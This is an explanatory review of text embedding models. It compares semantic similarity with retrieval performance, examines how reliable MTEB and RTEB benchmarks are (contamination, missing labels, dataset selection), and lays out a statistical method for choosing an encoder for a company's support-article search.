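Using the contrastive loss for everything lowers STS scores by about 10 to 12 points, partly because that loss needs matching pairs, so the researchers had to leave out pairs with low ratings. With MiniCPM, the model trained only with the contrastive loss scores 3.4 points below CoDiEmb on the Chinese version of STS-B, but 26.2 points below it on PAWS-X, which includes many pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. The size of the conflict therefore depends heavily on which STS datasets one uses.

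Zhang, Song and colleagues believe that keeping the tasks in separate steps stops them from interfering with each other. Another possible explanation for the gains is that separate steps make the search comparisons harder. Each search step compares a query with passages gathered from several processors, and in mixed steps some of those texts come from other datasets and are easy to reject. This would explain why separate steps help retrieval (by 1.8 to 2.7 points) more than STS (by 0.7 to 1.1).

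The models were trained on data from most of the test datasets, so their scores could be different on unfamiliar data. Every version also received instructions naming the task, so the same sentence could have different vectors for search and STS. The experiment therefore shows that one set of weights can serve both uses, but it doesn't show that one vector per sentence can.

The team later released Tencent Youtu Lab's *Youtu-Embedding*, which uses the same approach and ranked first on the Chinese MTEB in September 2025.

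Other changes to training can improve search without harming STS. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage before contrastive training in which the model has to write out the passage from the query's embedding, and the query from the passage's embedding. An embedding of the egg question must therefore hold clues to the answer as well as the meaning of the question. Across five language models, this stage raised retrieval scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points and changed STS scores by between -0.25 and +0.83. Some of the gain may come from more training, since the models without this stage trained for 2,000 fewer steps.

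### Merging and distilling models

A developer can also train several versions of a model and average their weights. With one version for search and one for STS, the merged weights are

$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\text{search}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{STS}}$$

The egg question then passes through a single network. Its vector is usually not the average of the two original models' vectors, because each layer transforms the output of the one before. Zhang, Song and colleagues note that Qwen3 Embedding and Gemini Embedding both merge versions saved during training, and Akram and colleagues cite EmbeddingGemma as another success. EmbeddingGemma, with about 300 million parameters, scores 55.7 on English retrieval and 83.6 on English STS, but these scores don't show how much merging contributed.

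CoDiEmb chooses *w* separately for each layer. The researchers train one model on search data and one on STS data, then measure how much each layer's parameters change. If a layer changes more during search training, the search model gets more weight in that layer. Their main results do not isolate the effect of this step.

Averaging the embeddings themselves has a more predictable result. In the two-number example, the average of the question's two vectors is (0.88, 0.44), which has a cosine of 0.89 with both the remark and the passage, so it suits neither use.

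*KinyaEmbed* (Ireddi, Devavarapu and Ntakirutimana, 2026) averages embeddings in this way for Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda. Each sentence passes through six versions of the model, with the one that had extra training on translations counting twice. Including that version raised the share of correctly matched translations in one test from 28.5% to 35.9%, but lowered the correlation with human relatedness ratings from 0.740 to 0.730.

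KinyaEmbed also shows that an encoder can still do much better at STS than at search. Of the models compared on those ratings, it had the highest correlation, but when given the titles of 300 Wikipedia articles, it found the right text for only 47.3% of them. A multilingual E5 model found the right text for 98.3%, although its correlation was only 0.598. KinyaEmbed had trained on paraphrases, inference examples and translations, but not on titles or queries paired with matching passages.

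Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The first stage of training for Jina's v5 models uses Qwen3-Embedding-4B as the teacher. In the small model, the student turns the egg question into 1,024 numbers, and an extra matrix expands these to the teacher's 2,560. For each text, the loss is

$$1-\cos(Wz_S+b,\;z_T)$$

where *z_S* and *z_T* are the student's and teacher's embeddings, and *W* and *b* are learned weights. Training moves the student's vector for the question towards the teacher's.

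The teacher's instruction affects what the student learns. In this stage, the teacher always used a general web search instruction. Akram and colleagues found that this worked poorly for clustering, so they distilled the clustering adapter again, this time instructing the teacher to identify the topic. The small model's English clustering score rose from 46.5 to 54.7, although the new training texts may also have helped.

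A student can also imitate the teacher's similarity scores instead of its vectors. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes KaLM-Embedding-V2 as combining this method with a contrastive loss. In tests by Akram and colleagues, imitating scores improved retrieval faster at first, but imitating vectors gave better final results.

### Embeddings without any training

Language models can produce embeddings without further training, which gives some idea of what they have learned before any training on rated pairs or search data. One method, PromptEOL, prompts the model to give a text's meaning in one word. The embedding of the egg question is the vector from which the model would predict that word.

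*ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with LLaMA-2-7B, which averaged 74.88 on seven STS datasets but only 26.92 on nine retrieval datasets. Su and colleagues' smallest contrastively trained model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 81.27 on STS and 50.06 on retrieval. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a language model already has much of what STS requires, while retrieval depends more on training with queries and passages.

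Lin and colleagues also embedded each text with its words in reverse order and averaged the two vectors. In these models, each word can take in information only from the words before it, so reversing the order gives it access to the words after it. This improved the embeddings for both uses, raising STS to 78.69 and retrieval to 34.15.

### What causes the trade-off?

The conflict between semantic similarity and retrieval seems to come mainly from the training data and losses. In the CoDiEmb experiment, every version received task instructions, but those trained on data for only one task did poorly on the other. Adding the missing data, with a suitable loss, removed most of the conflict without separate weights for each task.

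Leaving out information about the task also lowers scores. Specific instructions raised Qwen3's score by two points on English retrieval but only half a point on the multilingual tests. These gains are much smaller than the effect of training data in CoDiEmb, but both Qwen3 versions were given the general type of task, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with no instructions.

The egg example shows that a single vector per text must sometimes fail at one of the two uses. How often this affects scores is still unclear. Retraining CoDiEmb without instructions would help answer this, because each sentence would then have the same vector for both tests.

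### Scores from different settings

A model's STS and retrieval scores often come from two different sets of vectors. The small v5 model's scores of 60.1 on English retrieval and 88.1 on English STS come from different adapters, and its search queries also have a different prefix. Comparing models this way is fair for users who can choose the right setting for each use.

Separate adapters for retrieval and text matching are less helpful for a developer who wants to store one vector per document and use it both for search and for finding duplicates. Before the small v5 model had adapters, it scored 58.5 on retrieval and 82.3 on STS. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 86.6 on STS, which is higher than v5 without adapters but lower than v5 with its text-matching adapter. These scores don't show how well vectors from v5's retrieval adapter would do on STS, so the developer would have to test that directly.

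## What do current benchmark suites test, and how reliable are they?

Most developers who compare encoders start with MTEB's public leaderboard. It shows each model's overall rank and its average scores for STS, retrieval and the other categories. Since 2022, MTEB has grown into a family of suites, and search has much more weight in some of them than in others.

### What the suites contain

The original English suite has 56 datasets in seven categories: retrieval, reranking, STS, classification, clustering, pair classification and summarisation. Its retrieval datasets all come from BEIR. Elastic's *Evaluating search relevance part 1* groups them into areas such as argument retrieval (ArguAna), question answering (Natural Questions), passage retrieval (MS MARCO) and duplicate questions (Quora and CQADupStack). Because BEIR includes duplicate questions, even its average score doesn't measure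 asymmetric search alone.

For MMTEB, Enevoldsen and colleagues collected more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. They added categories such as bitext mining (finding a sentence's translation) and new kinds of search, including retrieval of computer code and long documents. They then built smaller suites from the collection, including version 2 of the English suite. That suite is easy to confuse with "MTEB v2", the new release of the evaluation software announced in Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025).

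RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, tests only search. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), it concentrates on law, finance, healthcare and programming, because older benchmarks often use academic datasets that differ from what companies search. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard lists 30 datasets in 22 languages.

| Suite | Datasets | STS | Retrieval | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
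| English MTEB, version 1 | 56 | 10 (18%) | 15 (27%) | 4 (7%) |
| English MTEB, version 2 | 41 | 9 (22%) | 10 (24%) | 2 (5%) |
| Multilingual MTEB | 132 | 16 (12%) | 18 (14%) | 6 (5%) |
| European MTEB | 74 | 9 (12%) | 15 (20%) | 3 (4%) |
| Indic MTEB | 23 | 1 (4%) | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |
| BEIR, as used in MTEB | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| RTEB | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

### How the overall score can mislead

MTEB has two overall means, both of which *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports for the English suite. Mean (Task) is the average over all datasets, and Mean (Task Type) is the average of the category averages. In English version 2, retrieval makes up 24% of Mean (Task) but only 14% of Mean (Task Type), where the single summarisation dataset counts as much as all ten retrieval datasets combined. Both means mix accuracy, nDCG@10, Spearman correlation and other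 measures, even though a one-point gain doesn't mean the same thing in each.

Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models by Borda count, a voting method in which each dataset is a voter. The more models a model beats on a dataset, the more points it earns there, regardless of the margin. Suppose model A beats model B by 90 to 89 and 80 to 79 on two datasets, but loses by 50 to 60 on a third. B has the higher mean (76.0 to 73.3), but A has the higher Borda count because it wins on two of the three datasets. Categories with more datasets still have more influence on the ranking. In the multilingual suite, classification has 43 votes and retrieval has 18.

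The model multilingual-e5-large-instruct ranked first in that suite on both mean scores and on Borda count, but second-placed GritLM-7B scored higher on retrieval and reranking. The last column below shows how much each category adds to the first model's lead in Mean (Task).

| Category | Datasets | E5-large-instruct | GritLM-7B | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 43 | 64.9 | 61.8 | +1.01 |
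| Bitext mining | 13 | 80.1 | 70.5 | +0.95 |
| STS | 16 | 76.8 | 73.3 | +0.42 |
| Clustering | 17 | 51.5 | 50.5 | +0.13 |
| Pair classification | 11 | 80.9 | 79.9 | +0.08 |
| Reranking | 6 | 62.6 | 63.8 | -0.05 |
| Retrieval | 18 | 57.1 | 58.3 | -0.16 |
| All datasets | 132 | 63.2 | 60.9 | +2.3 |

Most of the lead comes from classification and from matching translations, which matter little to someone building a search engine for one language. GritLM's advantage in retrieval barely affects the total score.

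### How MMTEB chose its datasets

Testing a moderately large language model on the original English suite could take two days on one graphics processor. To cut this cost, Enevoldsen and colleagues removed datasets whose results they could predict from the others:

1. Leave out one dataset, *t*, and one model, *m*.
2. Using the other models, fit a linear regression that predicts the score on *t* from the scores on the remaining datasets.
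3. Predict the score of *m* on *t*, where *s* stands for scores and *a* and *b* are the fitted values:

$$\hat{s}_{t,m}=a+\sum_{j\neq t} b_j\,s_{j,m}$$

4. Repeat this with each model left out in turn, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual scores on *t*.
5. Do the same for every dataset, and remove the most predictable one.
6. Start again with the remaining datasets. Stop when even the most predictable one has a correlation below 0.8 (for the multilingual suite) or 0.9 (for English version 2).

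If every encoder scores about three points higher on one STS dataset than on another, scores on either can be predicted from scores on the other, and the suite needs only one of them. Removing such redundant datasets, together with a manual review, reduced the English suite from 54 datasets to 41 and the multilingual suite from 343 to 132.

The researchers kept a dataset if the predicted scores were too far from the actual ones, even if the order was right. They also kept it if removing it would have emptied a category or, in the multilingual suite, left a language with no dataset in that category. They did this for diversity, but there is also a statistical reason. A regression fitted mostly on general-purpose encoders might predict retrieval well from STS and other scores, but a suite that then dropped retrieval would not show the strength of a search specialist such as GTR.

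The procedure needs scores from many models to work well, but the paper's main results cover only 12. If the regression used those models, the first round for English fitted weights for 53 datasets to the scores of 11 models. Many different sets of weights would fit those scores perfectly. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.9 also has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.98, so the stopping point is imprecise. The result still looks reasonable because the two English versions rank the tested models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

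The researchers also shrank the retrieval collections. They combined the rankings of BM25 and two E5 models, kept the top 250 documents for each query, and merged these into a new collection. They limited each dataset to 1,000 queries, so the largest collections fell from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. In their initial tests, scores hardly changed and the order of the models stayed the same.

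This method could favour encoders that work differently from those three. If a new encoder ranks an irrelevant document near the top, and none of the three did, that document is probably missing from the small collection. The encoder then scores higher than it would on the full collection.

### How well do people do on these tests?

It is hard to know whether a score of 85 is good without knowing how people would do. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *HUME*, had people complete samples from 16 MTEB datasets, some in several languages, and scored them in the same way as 13 embedding models. People averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. These are the English averages:

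| Category | People | Best model in the category |
|---|---|---|
| STS | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| Reranking | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Classification | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Clustering | 67.4 | 85.1 |

A model can beat people on these benchmarks without understanding the texts better, because the scores measure agreement with existing labels. If the labels follow an arbitrary pattern, a model may have learned it in training, while a person has to guess. On a dataset that assigns one emotion to each message, people matched the label only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other. When people grouped scientific papers by subject, they agreed no more than they would by chance.

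STS has a similar problem in Russian. On a set of news articles, people's ratings had a correlation of only 58.7 with the official ones. El Assadi and colleagues blame errors made when software extracted the articles' text, and they recommend replacing all three datasets. MTEB's maintainers do revise their data, and they mark revised versions with names such as "StackExchangeClustering.v2". *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) also describes automatic checks for faulty datasets.

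Annotators agreed with each other more on reranking, where their rankings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.85, than on STS, where the correlations were 0.58 to 0.77. The researchers used reranking to represent search in general because annotators can't read thousands of candidates per query, so there is no human score for retrieval from a full collection.

The samples were small, with 20 to 49 queries for reranking and 30 to 50 pairs for STS. For a correlation of 0.83 over 40 pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.92, so on a single STS dataset the gap between people and the best model could easily be due to chance. Two people annotated the English data, and one person annotated each of the other languages. All the annotators were men aged 20 to 35 who co-wrote the paper.

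### Same meaning, different words

Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, tested whether scores survive a change of wording. Each time they ran a test, a language model paraphrased the texts, and they averaged the results over six runs. Here are the scores of five encoders before and after paraphrasing, for nine English STS datasets and two search tasks:

| Encoder | STS average | ArguAna (retrieval) | AskUbuntu (reranking) |
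|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 → 79.9 | 75.3 → 73.3 | 67.6 → 65.0 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 → 79.3 | 65.1 → 61.4 | 65.2 → 63.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 81.5 → 78.8 | 53.3 → 49.5 | 60.0 → 59.3 |
| MPNet | 80.4 → 75.4 | 45.8 → 45.4 | 65.8 → 64.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 69.3 → 67.6 | 29.7 → 33.1 | 48.5 → 48.9 |

On average, scores fell by 3.9 points on STS, 1.3 on ArguAna and 1.2 on AskUbuntu. EmbeddingGemma probably ran with the wrong settings, since Akram and colleagues report an English STS average of 83.6 for it. Without EmbeddingGemma, the average drops are 4.4, 2.5 and 1.5 points, respectively.

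Frank and Afli suspect that encoders rely on shortcuts in the wording and may be overfitted to MTEB. But the language model that judged the paraphrases rated their similarity to the originals at only 4.26 out of 5 on average, so the human ratings of the original pairs don't quite apply to the paraphrased ones. Imperfect paraphrases would hurt STS more than search, because STS depends on fine differences between ratings, while a slightly altered passage usually still answers the query.

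Paraphrasing does not change the order of the five encoders in any of the three columns, so the original scores may be too high but still rank these models correctly. Rankings on individual datasets are less stable. On the 2012 STS data, Qwen3 lost 14.2 points and fell from first place to third.

Larger changes to the texts can produce a wide gap between models that had nearly equal scores. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports scores on original and harder versions of MTEB datasets. On Banking77, which tests how well models sort bank customers' questions by purpose, F2LLM-v2-4B led Jina's small v5 model by 0.3 points on the original data and by 8.0 on the harder version.

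### Other datasets, other winners

A leaderboard's order also depends on which datasets it includes and how it combines their scores. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) varied both in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, using results from MTEB's multilingual leaderboard. For each language and category, they grouped datasets whose model scores correlated above 0.9. They then drew one dataset at random from each group, repeated this three times, and ranked the models with 15 formulas.

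They call a model robust if the variance of its rank is low, so a model that comes 2nd, 3rd and 2nd counts as robust but one that comes 1st, 6th and 11th does not. For English retrieval, only one leading model, bilingual-embedding-large, was robust to changes in both the datasets and the formula. The steadiest models in other categories were different, such as llama-embed-nemotron-8b for STS and reranking, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for classification.

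The study doesn't show that bilingual-embedding-large is the best English search encoder, because it included only open models whose developers had reported no training on any dataset in the category, which probably excluded many strong search encoders. Three random draws are also too few to measure variance precisely. But the study gives good reason to doubt small differences between neighbouring models on the retrieval leaderboard.

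### Has the model seen the test?

Contamination can raise a model's score without making it more useful. The model may have trained on the test items themselves or on the training part of the same dataset, which has the same style and subjects. Frank and Afli distinguish this from concentrating training on the fields that a benchmark covers. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul points out that because MTEB's test data is public, a developer can also try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, without training on any MTEB data.

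English version 2 leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often train models on them. The English MiniLM and MPNet models did worse on version 2 than on version 1, and Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is because those models were trained on the two missing datasets. Training on test datasets can also inflate STS scores. Jina's text-matching adapter was trained on SICK and data from the 2012 STS contest, and English version 2 uses both as tests.

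MTEB's leaderboard shows a "zero-shot" score, the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model's developer has not reported training on. According to Hugging Face, a model with a slightly lower benchmark score but a higher zero-shot score is often the better choice. But the zero-shot score relies on developers' disclosures and usually covers only the training part of each dataset. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a smaller retrieval benchmark built from public data, warns that models trained on huge amounts of web text may have been exposed to test queries and documents anyway.

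### The dispute over RTEB's private data

RTEB was supposed to solve this problem with private datasets. The announcement listed 20 open datasets and 13 private ones that only MTEB's maintainers could use. A much worse score on the private data would suggest that a model had overfit to the open data.

Octen, a developer of embedding models, objected that some competitors had access to the private datasets. Octen had an interest in the outcome because its own model was competing for first place. MTEB then removed the private average from the leaderboard and changed its code to rank models on RTEB's open datasets alone. MTEB describes the removal as temporary on the leaderboard page, but for now RTEB's public ranking offers no check against contamination.

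Octen published both averages for 18 models. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.83, so they broadly agree. Every model scores higher on the private data, which must therefore be easier, and a simple comparison of the two scores reveals little about overfitting. It is more useful to compare models with each other:

| Model | Open datasets | Private datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 | 81.6 |
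| voyage-3-large | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.1 | 78.4 |

Octen's further training of Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised its score by 6.4 points on the open data but only 3.2 on the private data, though Octen regards its model's similar scores on the two as proof that it doesn't overfit. Octen had generated training data for RTEB's four fields and 20 languages, which may have helped more with the open datasets. There was also less room to improve on the private ones. The strong result of voyage-3-large on the private data fits the complaint about unequal access, but it could equally mean that other developers had tuned their models to the open data.

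Some of the private datasets also drew on public sources. One combines FiQA, a financial dataset in BEIR, with other material, and another reworks a published set of financial questions. A model could therefore have trained on the sources even if its developer never saw the private versions.

Some RTEB datasets are also very small. The announcement says each has at least 1,000 documents and 50 queries, but it lists one with 197 statutes and another with 200 legal documents. If nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.35 across queries, an average over 50 queries has a standard error of 0.35/√50, which is about 0.05, or five points on a 100-point scale. Comparing two models on the same queries is more precise, but a small gap is still weak evidence that one model is better.

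### Relevant texts that nobody labelled

STS annotators rate every pair in the dataset, but search datasets have too many pairs for this. For example, 1,000 queries and 250,000 documents make 250 million pairs. Annotators therefore check only a few candidates per query, and the usual measures count every unlabelled text as irrelevant.

Suppose four passages give the correct boiling time for an egg, but only one is labelled relevant. An encoder that ranks the labelled passage first scores 1 on both reciprocal rank and nDCG@10. An encoder that ranks it fourth, behind the other three, scores 0.25 and 0.43, even though its list is equally good. If all four passages were labelled relevant, both encoders would score 1 on both measures.

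Missing labels are especially unfair to an encoder that finds good passages earlier systems missed, because annotators often choose which passages to check from those systems' results. This may explain many of the supposed errors that Benescu and de Jong examined on TREC-DL 2019. Randomly missing labels also add noise to search scores, which weakens the scores' correlation with any other test, including STS.

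Existing labels can be biased too. The labels in one of RTEB's private sets of German court decisions depend partly on BM25 scores, which favours encoders that match keywords. About half of RTEB's retrieval datasets started as question-answering data, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the questions may share many words with the passages that answer them.

Language models could cheaply fill the gaps in relevance labels. ZeroEntropy's *Beyond Binary* (2026) used three language models to regrade relevance in 28 MTEB retrieval datasets, replacing labels that mostly marked texts as either relevant or not. With the new grades, the company's own model, zembed-1, rose to first among 16 encoders.

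Two reasons for caution are the company's commercial interest and the uncertain quality of labels made by language models. El Assadi and colleagues gave nine language models the same reranking tasks as people. The best language model scored 78.0, compared with 88.3 for people and 94.8 for the best embedding model. ZeroEntropy used different language models, so its labels may be better, but confirming this would require checking them against human judgements.

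## How should an evaluator choose tests for a given use?

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants better search for its 8,000 support articles. Customers type a few words, such as "invoice export fails", and see ten results. The company uses BM25 keyword search and is considering several encoders. It can compare them in three steps that suit most uses. It first works out how the application uses similarity scores, then draws up a shortlist from public tests, and finally compares the shortlisted encoders on its own queries.

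### What does the application do with the scores?

Reimers and colleagues ended their 2016 paper with a framework for choosing an STS measure to suit a use. It asks three questions:

- How many texts does the application compare? It may compare one text with one other (1:1) or with many (1:n).
- Which results does it use? It may use all of them, the *k* best, or those above a threshold.
- What does it need from each result? It may need the value itself, the rank, or a class such as "duplicate".

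The answers can combine in 18 ways, but only nine make sense. A single comparison, for example, has no rank. The framework proposes a measure for each of the nine, including these four:

| Use | Texts compared | Results used | Information needed | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1:n | 10 best | Rank | nDCG@10 |
| Marking support tickets as duplicates or not | 1:n | All | Class | Harmonic mean of two F1 scores |
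| Listing likely duplicates above a threshold, best first | 1:n | Above threshold | Rank | Harmonic mean of the two F1 scores and Spearman correlation |
| Reporting the similarity of two texts as a number | 1:1 | All | Value | Pearson correlation |

One F1 score covers similar pairs and the other covers dissimilar pairs. The harmonic mean of scores *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either score is low. An encoder that scores 0.9 on dissimilar pairs and 0.3 on similar ones gets 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.6.

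Reimers and colleagues left an extensive evaluation of the framework to future research, and their experiment gives it mixed support. As expected under the framework, the harmonic mean of the F1 scores best predicted how well systems judge whether two articles are related. But it also predicted performance on the search task better than nDCG did.

The framework also changes only how one scores the sentence pairs, so calculating nDCG on STS data does not add any queries or support articles. Pearson correlation can be perfect even when every score is 20 points too high, so a developer who shows users "80% similar" should also check the average error.

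The three questions are therefore most useful for choosing a measure to apply to the task's own data. For the support search, that measure is nDCG@10 on real queries and articles. If each query has exactly one relevant article, MRR is enough, and *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) uses it for that reason.

### Drawing up a shortlist from public tasks

A public task is a good guide if it resembles the intended use in type of text, length, domain and language. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, the leaderboard can now filter results by domain, language and task. For the accounting company, some of the options compare as follows:

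| Public task | What it matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B | A sentence with another sentence | Leave out, because it has no queries |
| MS MARCO | Short web queries with passages | Right type of text, but many encoders have trained on it |
| FiQA | Financial questions with forum passages | Keep, unless a candidate has trained on it |
| CQADupStack | Technical questions with similar questions | Keep as a secondary test, because the targets are not answers |
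| ArguAna | Arguments with counter-arguments | Leave out |
| LegalQuAD | German questions with legal documents | Add if the company has German customers, although the domain is wrong |

FiQA fits the domain well. In Baidya's example, a question about switching to a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, matches a passage that discusses tax treatment in quite different words.

If one candidate has trained on a task, the evaluator should drop that task for every candidate. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) does this by also reporting an average without MS MARCO, because rival models had trained on it and the Granite models had not. Dropping a task for only one model makes the averages incomparable. In Baidya's results, for example, the model BGE-M3 has no score on TREC-COVID, a set of searches for COVID-19 research. Its average over the other three datasets is 0.437, which is 0.109 below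 multilingual E5-large's average over all four. On the three datasets they share, the gap is only 0.057.

The evaluator should also choose each model's instruction before comparing scores. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) recalculated MTEB rankings with different instructions and found that the order of models could change. For the larger models, most of the changes in rank came from the instructions given to competitors. It is therefore unfair to choose the best instruction for a favoured model while leaving the others at their defaults, or to test every model with one instruction that suits only some of them.

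The evaluator should check text length separately, because most encoders ignore any text beyond their maximum input length without warning. If the company plans to split long articles into passages, it should split them the same way in its tests.

### Do public scores predict results on private data?

Public scores can identify strong candidates but often put close ones in the wrong order. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compared how 11 encoders, all trained on MS MARCO, ranked on that collection and on ten others. Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.524, so about 76% of pairs kept their order. It ranged from 0.782 on Natural Questions to 0.018 on ArguAna, where the MS MARCO ranking was little better than chance.

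A developer who picked the model that scored best on MS MARCO would have lost an average of 12.6% of nDCG@10 compared with picking the best model for each collection. On the same data, choosing the model with the best average on nine of the ten unfamiliar collections and using it on the tenth loses only about 2.2% on average. This method picks Contriever every time, so the result depends heavily on one model's consistency.

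More recent evidence supports this, including the broad agreement between RTEB's open and private rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared a ranking based on public question-answering data with one that also included internal data. The correlation was 0.877, but 41% of the models moved by five places or more, and the higher-ranked models moved most. The models were not encoders, and both rankings used the public data, which makes them look more alike than rankings from separate tests would.

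Company data can also be harder in absolute terms. Wei, Han and Yang report in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval* that general-purpose encoders become less effective on private datasets, which often contain specialised terms. To address this, they train the encoder further, using BM25's rankings of the company's documents as a guide.

Researchers have tested ways to choose an encoder for a private collection without labelling anything. Khramtsova and colleagues tried five, including one that checked how similar the new documents' embeddings were to those of the training documents. The best had an average tau of 0.247, less than half that of the MS MARCO ranking. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, had more success ranking encoders by how well each one's embeddings could predict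 those of others. Their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with performance across 56 language tasks. But those tasks involved training a small neural network on the embeddings, so the result doesn't show that the method works for search.

### Collecting queries

The accounting company should draw a random sample from its search log, so that common questions appear in the test about as often as customers ask them. People who write their own test queries tend to make them tidier than real ones. jxnl.co (2025) contrasts a typical generated question, "What is the purpose of artifact versioning in Weights & Biases?", with what a user would more likely type, "artifact versioning not working".

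The contrast comes from a talk about *Generative Benchmarking*, a study by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues that closely resembles the support case. They used queries that people had sent to the technical support bot of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. They examined 693 queries by hand and found relevant documentation for 560. The other 133, or 19%, had no answer in the collection.

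Ranking measures can't score a query with no relevant article, so the accounting company should keep such queries in a separate set. The company can use them to identify missing articles and to help test a threshold below which the search engine shows no result.

A new product has no search log. To see whether generated queries could replace real ones, Hong and colleagues gave a language model a document, a description of the support bot and some real queries as examples, and asked it for a realistic query. These are the nDCG@10 scores of four encoders:

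| Encoder | Real queries | Generated queries |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.282 | 0.397 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.402 | 0.512 |

The generated queries were easier than the real ones for every encoder, but the models ranked in the same order on both, except that the top two swapped places. Hong and colleagues regard those two as close, but Jina's model led by 0.059 on the real queries and came second on the generated ones.

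Synthetic tests seem good enough for a rough ranking of models. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for bibliographic tasks, ranked 24 embedding models on how well they handled subjects, and the order was much the same as on two natural collections. The natural collections agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.958), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Judging which articles are relevant

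Nobody at the company can check 8,000 articles for each of several hundred queries. The usual solution is pooling:

1. Run each query through several systems, including BM25 and every encoder on the shortlist.
2. Take the top ten results from each and merge them, removing duplicates.
3. Shuffle the merged list and hide which system found which article.
4. Have someone who knows the product grade each article, for example 2 if it solves the customer's problem, 1 if it helps and 0 otherwise.

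With BM25 and three encoders, a query has at most 40 candidates. If overlap reduces this to 20 on average, 300 queries require 6,000 judgements, which take about 33 hours at 20 seconds each. Two people should grade some of the same queries to show how closely they agree.

Keyword search belongs in the pool because it fails on different queries than encoders do. Hong and colleagues pooled the top ten documents from four encoders but no keyword search. For 76 of the 560 answerable queries, or 14%, the pool contained no relevant document, and they found one only by searching the documentation by hand. A keyword search such as BM25 might have found some of the missing documents, especially where a query contained an exact product name or error message, but the study did not test this.

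If the company later considers a new encoder, someone must also grade any ungraded articles in that encoder's top ten, so that missing labels don't lower its score.

Taking labels from existing records, such as the links that support staff paste into tickets, is less work but can favour one kind of system. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) shows this for code search, where evaluators often count all the files in a past change as relevant to its description. Those files include tests, which are programs that check other code. Search with embeddings ranked a test file first for 59% of one set of queries, compared with 34% for BM25. Counting test files as relevant therefore helps the encoders.

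Labels taken from links in support tickets may have the opposite bias and favour BM25, because staff probably found many of the linked articles with the company's existing keyword search.

### How many queries are enough?

The company should compare two encoders query by query. For each query, it subtracts one encoder's nDCG@10 from the other's, then averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s* over *n* queries, the 95% interval extends on either side of the average by

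$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Comparing the encoders on the same queries makes this interval much narrower. Suppose each encoder's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35. With a separate sample of queries for each encoder, *s* would be √(0.35² + 0.35²), or 0.49. When the encoders share queries, a hard query usually lowers both scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, *s* falls to √(2 × 0.35² × 0.25), or about 0.25. The company then needs about a quarter as many queries for the same precision.

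The table assumes *s* is 0.25. The last column gives the true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. This gap is larger than the half-width because random variation can make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

| Queries | Half-width of the 95% interval | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 600 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 2,400 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

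A measured gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about 0.035 with 200 queries, or about 0.02 with 600. Halving the interval takes four times as many queries. The value of 0.25 for *s* is an assumption, so the company should grade about 50 queries first, calculate *s* from them, and then decide how many more it needs.

Suppose the company grades 300 queries and gets averages of 0.62 for encoder A, 0.61 for B and 0.55 for BM25. If *s* is 0.25 for each comparison, the half-width is 0.028. Both encoders clearly beat BM25, but the 0.01 difference between A and B is smaller than the half-width, so the company might as well choose the cheaper encoder. It should also read the queries with the largest score differences. If BM25 scores higher mainly on error codes, for example, combining it with an encoder may work better than replacing it.

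The same arithmetic applies to published results. Hong and colleagues stress that text-embedding-3-large beat jina-embeddings-v3 by 0.015 nDCG@10 on the support queries, although Jina's model does better on MTEB's English tasks. With 560 queries and an *s* of 0.25, the half-width is 0.021, so the reversal could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also weighted some queries more heavily, which makes the estimate less precise.

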